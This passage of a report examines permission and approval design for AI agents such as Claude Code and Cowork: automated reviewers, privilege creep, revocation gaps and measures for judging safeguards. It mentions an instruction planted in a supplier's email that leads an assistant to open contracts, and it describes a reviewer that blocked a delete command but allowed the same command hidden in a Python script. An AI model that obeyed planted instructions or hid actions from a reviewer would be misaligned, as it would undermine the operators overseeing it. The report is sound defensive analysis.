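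Codex did better on this point by giving its automatic review a visible switch, which is off by default. But the switch applies to every tool in a session, so a user can't leave web requests to the reviewer and still approve messages themselves.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research systems published between 2024 and 2026, and looked for three qualities:

- **Low effort.** The user can write rules in ordinary language, or the system works them out. Twelve systems aimed for this.
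- **Formal rules.** The system states its rules in a precise form that software can check. Eleven did so.
- **Deterministic enforcement.** The same call under the same rule always gets the same result, because no model makes the final check. Twelve had this.

None of the systems combined low effort, deterministic enforcement and formal rules. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five had deterministic enforcement, two had formal rules, and none had both. Nor had anyone formally proved that the software enforcing the rules worked correctly. Michael and Roesner think a system could combine all three properties, since existing systems already combine them in pairs.

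Rules written in ordinary language may be hard to enforce consistently. If a user writes "don't send anything confidential", a model usually has to decide what "confidential" covers, and it may decide differently next time. ConLeash, for example, checks its rules with conventional software but relies on a language model to label each call, so the check can be predictable and still use a wrong label.

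One reply to this criticism is that manual approval offers less control than it seems to. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Participants in Yan's study approved much of the overreach they were asked about. Replacing an inattentive person with an opaque automated reviewer could therefore prevent more harm, even if the person feels less in control.

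That reply addresses the concern about safety but not the one about transparency. Users still need to know when a reviewer is deciding, what it allowed and how to turn it off, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Claude Code partly meets this standard because users can switch auto mode off and edit its list of trusted destinations, its blocked actions and its exceptions. The chatbot's "Needs approval" setting offered none of this when Michael and Roesner tested it. Their study covered products from two companies, either of which may have changed its settings since.

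### What people still approve themselves

Vorwerck interviewed staff at three Anthropic customers who use auto mode for most of their work but keep some decisions for people. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each comment before Claude posts it on a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. A cloud engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call himself. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they don't show how common the practice is, but the decisions they kept for people involve kinds of action that a sandbox can't contain.

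The same division would suit the office assistant. It could work on copies of files inside a sandbox without asking, and the reviewer could check web requests and calendar changes that affect other people. Payments and unusual emails should go to the reviewer first and then to a person. If the reviewer blocks one, the host shouldn't simply show the user an "allow anyway" button, because many users would press it. Codex's approach is safer, since the user has to find the exact action in a list before the agent can try it again.

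## Revoking old permissions and measuring the design

Even a careful set of rules tends to become more permissive with use, because people add permissions when a job is blocked and have little reason to remove them once it is finished. Rathee and colleagues call this privilege creep and note that users rarely revoke permissions they granted under a deadline. An automated reviewer doesn't solve this, since it handles new requests but leaves the old rules in place.

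### How permissions grow

Suppose the office manager is renewing a lease in March and clicks "always allow" when the assistant asks to read the contracts folder. The decision is reasonable at the time, but the renewal takes a week and the permission has no end date. If nobody reviews it, an instruction planted in a supplier's email in October could make the assistant open those contracts without asking first.

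A rule can also be wider than it looks from the start. A Claude Code user tired of approving Python scripts can allow every command that begins with "python", which in practice permits almost any command. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written at least one "allow" rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether those two figures are shares of all active users, which would mean about 48% had in effect allowed any command, or only of users who had written a rule, which would mean about 24% had. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

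In the same data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed.

Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again once the user switches modes. The reviewer that replaces them also has trouble with scripts. Rathee and colleagues describe a case in which it blocked a command to delete everything in a folder but allowed a harmlessly named Python file containing the same command.

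A saved setting can allow more actions without approval when the product around it changes. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes an agent for office work that, in Manual mode, asks before using a connected tool set to "Needs approval". In Auto mode, it uses the tool without asking unless an automated check flags the action. Auto is becoming the default on most plans for people who have not chosen a mode, so some of them will be asked less often without having changed anything. A newer setting, "Always ask", is meant to require a person's answer in every mode, but choosing "Always allow" for the tool or its group overrides it, even if the user chooses it just once on a phone.

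### Tools that change and grants that overlap

A developer may change a tool after an operator approves it. A rule that names only "send mail" still matches after the server adds an argument for forwarding whole folders.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) shows how this can happen in a system with much finer permissions. The system, also called AC4A, controls what agents can reach through software interfaces and web pages. Each permission pairs a resource, such as the calendar for October 2026, with an action, such as reading. Resources form a tree, so permission for a month covers its days. If the calendar's developer later adds working hours under each day, existing permissions cover those too. This keeps old permissions working, but an operator who agreed to share meetings now also shares working hours.

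AC4A uses a configuration file to match parts of a web page to the permissions they require, and it hides any part the agent lacks permission to see. Parts that match nothing in the file stay visible, so if a redesign changes the part that holds private data, the file may no longer match it and the agent could see the data without permission.

AC4A also illustrates why removing a permission may not remove access. When an agent makes a call, AC4A takes the resources the call needs and subtracts whatever each grant covers. The call runs only if nothing is left. If N is what the call needs and G₁ to Gₙ are the grants for that action, the condition is

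N ⊆ G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ.

Revoking G₁ therefore removes only the part that no other grant covers. Suppose the operator lets the assistant read the calendar for October and later for the whole of 2026. Revoking the October grant changes nothing, because the grant for the year still covers October. If the operator had granted the year first, AC4A would have flagged the October grant as redundant. When the October grant comes first, AC4A keeps both, and Sharma and Grossman leave managing the overlap to the user.

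### Where revocation is missing

Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them. Two of the six allow this only between sessions, which is little help if a long session is going wrong. Some of the other 15 might support revocation even if their papers don't describe it, since many are prototypes built to test a different idea. Commercial agents generally did better.

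Claude Cowork was an exception when Michael and Roesner tested it in late May and early June 2026. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access in the app. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions kept theirs if the user reopened them. As far as the researchers could tell, a user could permanently revoke access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

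Cowork has since changed, but it is not clear that this gap has closed. Legouge (2026) reports in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* that from 6 October new tasks on the Pro and Max plans run on Anthropic's servers, while tasks begun on a user's computer stay there. A cloud session can reach local files only through the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with remote execution in Claude Cowork*, closing the app cuts the session off from the computer. This suspends access but does not revoke it. Anthropic's introductory guide explains how to delete a task, which should at least prevent anyone from reopening it with its old access. The guide gives no steps for disconnecting a folder from a task that continues.

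Projects in Cowork make some permissions last longer. Anthropic says that when a user starts a session inside a project, the project's folders are already connected, and what Claude learns is saved to the project's memory for later sessions. An operator who removes a folder would also need to check that memory, because the agent may have kept notes on what it read.

### A routine for removing permissions

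Operators can limit a permission most easily when they grant it. The office assistant's permission to pay invoices could end with the monthly payment run, and its access to the sales folder could end with the project. Permissions for everyday work, such as reading the calendar, could last three months. Renewing all seven of the assistant's enabled tools every three months would take 28 decisions a year. If every permission expired after each task, 20 tasks a day with two permissions each would produce 40 requests a day, four times as many as for the ten serious calls. Short expiry is therefore best kept for powerful tools.

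Approvals for scheduled work need an end date as well. Cowork users can choose "Allow for all scheduled runs" so that a task doesn't wait for an answer when nobody is there. Without an end date, that approval could last as long as the schedule.

The host can find unused permissions in its log. AC4A records which permission allowed each access, so an operator could see which ones haven't been used recently. Anthropic tells Cowork users that the damage when something goes wrong depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do. An unused permission increases the possible damage without helping with any work.

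The waiting period before revoking unused access should be longer than the usual gap between uses. If an agent uses a tool once a month on average, at random times, the chance of no use in 30 days is e⁻¹, or 37%, and in 90 days e⁻³, or 5%. A 90-day waiting period would therefore revoke access to few tools that people still need, although they would have to enable a tool for the annual accounts again each year.

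To catch tools that change, the host can save a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and argument schema when the operator approves the tool. If the fingerprint later differs, the host should switch the tool off and show the operator the old and new versions side by side. Some changes will only correct spelling, so the host could automatically accept wording changes on servers the firm runs itself. This method misses changes to a tool's code that leave its description unchanged. If the server is installed on the firm's own computers, the operator can pin its version and review updates before installing them. The operator can't do this on somebody else's server, so the credential has to limit what the tool can do.

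Operators also need one list of all the permissions they have granted, with a button to revoke each one. AC4A's dashboard offers such a list. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements. The list would help meet them if each entry showed who granted the permission and for what task.

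After a revocation, the host should show what the agent can still reach through other grants. AC4A's subtraction could compute this, since the dashboard already uses it to show which permission a refused call lacked. The revocation should also apply immediately to running sessions, old sessions and scheduled tasks. The operator can test it by asking the assistant to open the folder and checking that the host refuses.

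### Eight measures

An operator can tell whether the rules work only by measuring several things together, because almost any single measure can be improved by making another worse. Yan defines two of them as

required-completion rate = required actions executed / all required actions

and

overreach-blocking rate = overreach actions blocked / all overreach actions.

Yan reports the two side by side and does not merge them into one score. The table adds six more measures.

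| Measure | A bad reading | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Required tasks completed | The assistant often stops for lack of access | Enable the missing tool or widen one scope |
| Overreach blocked | Unauthorised actions run in a scripted test | Narrow the scope or ban the action |
| Needless denials | The host or the operator keeps refusing the same harmless call | Add a narrow "allow" rule |
| Requests per day | More than about 50, or a steady rise | Let reversible actions run, or group requests into a plan |
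| Total attention, including set-up | Supervising a task takes longer than doing it | Simplify the rules, or take the task away from the agent |
| Catch rate on planted tests | People approve most of the dangerous requests | Ask less often, make requests clearer, add a reviewer or ban the action |
| Unused grants | Many permissions idle for 90 days | Remove them and shorten expiry dates |
| Sessions that bypass checks | Any such session outside a sandbox | Fix the rule that people were avoiding, then lock the setting |

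The number of requests is a poor measure of the attention they take. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules received 39% fewer requests than people who approved everything, but their total time, including writing the rules, was only 9% lower. After adjustment, the saving was 12.9 seconds, with a 95% interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. People with an automated reviewer also had fewer requests than people who approved everything, but they spent about 12 seconds on each instead of about 8, and they did not block more overreach.

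Denials are easier to count than to judge. The participants who approved everything let 94.1% of required actions run, so they refused about one in 17 actions their tasks needed. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included a denial by the automated reviewer, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate work. The count alone can't establish either point, because someone would have to read a sample of the denials and decide which were right.

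Overreach is harder still to measure in ordinary use, because nobody knows how much of it went unnoticed. Reading random log entries works badly when problems are rare. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator would have to read about 3,000 calls to have a 95% chance of finding one. With a scripted day like Yan's, in which the unauthorised actions are fixed in advance, the operator can measure overreach in minutes. The operator could run it on a copy of the office's mail and files after every major change to the rules.

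The operator can measure how well people judge requests by planting fake dangerous ones that never run, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. One test a week gives about 50 a year, alongside 2,500 real requests if the assistant asks ten times each working day. If the person refused 8 of the 50, the catch rate would be 16%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 29%. Fifty tests are enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who approves everything, but not to detect a small improvement. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and the tests should vary so that people don't learn to recognise them.

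If people switch the checks off, requests per day fall and needless denials disappear, so the design appears to have improved. An operator who sees a sudden drop in requests should first look at whether the share of sessions that bypass checks has risen.

### Three set-ups for the office assistant

An operator can use these measures to compare three ways of configuring the assistant. In the first, the assistant asks about all 200 daily calls. In the second, the operator forbids the 10 calls that send something out or cannot be undone and lets the rest run. In the third, the operator enables reading and reversible changes within a limited scope, such as the sales folder and the shared calendar, and has the assistant ask about those 10 calls.

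The figures below keep the earlier assumptions: 20 tasks a day, with the 10 serious calls in different tasks, 50 dangerous calls a year, and a person who catches 17% of dangerous calls in the first 50 requests of a day and 5% after that. They also assume that:

- people refuse 3% of harmless requests, as Claude Code's users do;
- a request takes 8 seconds when there are many and 12 seconds when there are few, as in Yan's experiment;
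- a person needs one minute to finish each job that the ban interrupts;
- writing and reviewing the scoped rules takes three hours a year.

| Measure | Ask about all 200 | Forbid the 10 | Allow within a scope, ask about the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the assistant can finish, of 20 | Up to 20 | 10 | Up to 20 |
| Dangerous calls stopped a year, of 50 | 4 | 50 | 8 or 9 |
| The same, if a quarter of dangerous calls are outside the 10 | 4 | 37 or 38 | 6, or 12 to 13 if the scope stops half of that quarter |
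| Harmless calls stopped per day | 6 | 10 | Fewer than 1, plus any outside the scope |
| Requests per day | 200 | 0 | 10 |
| Attention per day | 27 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Catch rate on planted tests | 8% | No requests to test | 17% |
| Standing permissions to review | None | Few, but broad | Most |

The ban stops the largest number of dangerous calls and requires no approvals. The scoped design does best on completed work, needless denials and attention. Asking about everything does best only on standing permissions, because it has none that could go out of date. It probably also does worst on bypassed checks, since Gusto's engineers were turning protection off to escape constant requests. If the operator switched the checks off on a quarter of days, asking about everything would stop 3 dangerous calls a year instead of 4.

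Asking about everything would compare better with the scoped design if attention did not fall with repetition, or if most dangerous calls were outside the ten. In the second case, the scoped design would still stop more dangerous calls if its scope stopped more than 8% of the dangerous reads and reversible changes, however many dangerous calls were outside the ten.

The scope also has to fit the work. If 5% of the assistant's other 190 calls were useful but fell outside the scope, the host would stop about as many harmless calls as the ban does. In the developers' sessions that Li and colleagues used to test ConLeash, 19% of calls crossed an approved boundary. At that rate, an assistant that asked about each crossing would make 46 requests a day, which would take up about 10 minutes, as much time as the ban does.

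The choice between the ban and the scoped design depends mainly on how common dangerous calls are. Over a year, the ban takes 29 more hours of someone's time, or 7 minutes a day, and stops about 41 more dangerous calls. It is worthwhile if the average dangerous call would hurt the firm more than losing about 42 minutes of someone's time, as a misdirected payment easily would. But the rate of one dangerous call in 1,000 is invented. If the rate were only one in 100,000, the ban would take about 70 extra hours for each additional dangerous call it stopped. The figure of 50 dangerous calls stopped by the ban is also a maximum, because a person who finishes the jobs by hand can pay a forged invoice too.

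An automated reviewer would narrow the gap between the scoped design and the ban. If Anthropic's error rates for coding also applied to office work, a reviewer that checked calls before the person did would raise the number of dangerous calls the scoped design stops from 8 or 9 a year to about 42. The ban would then stop only about 8 more a year, for the same 29 hours.
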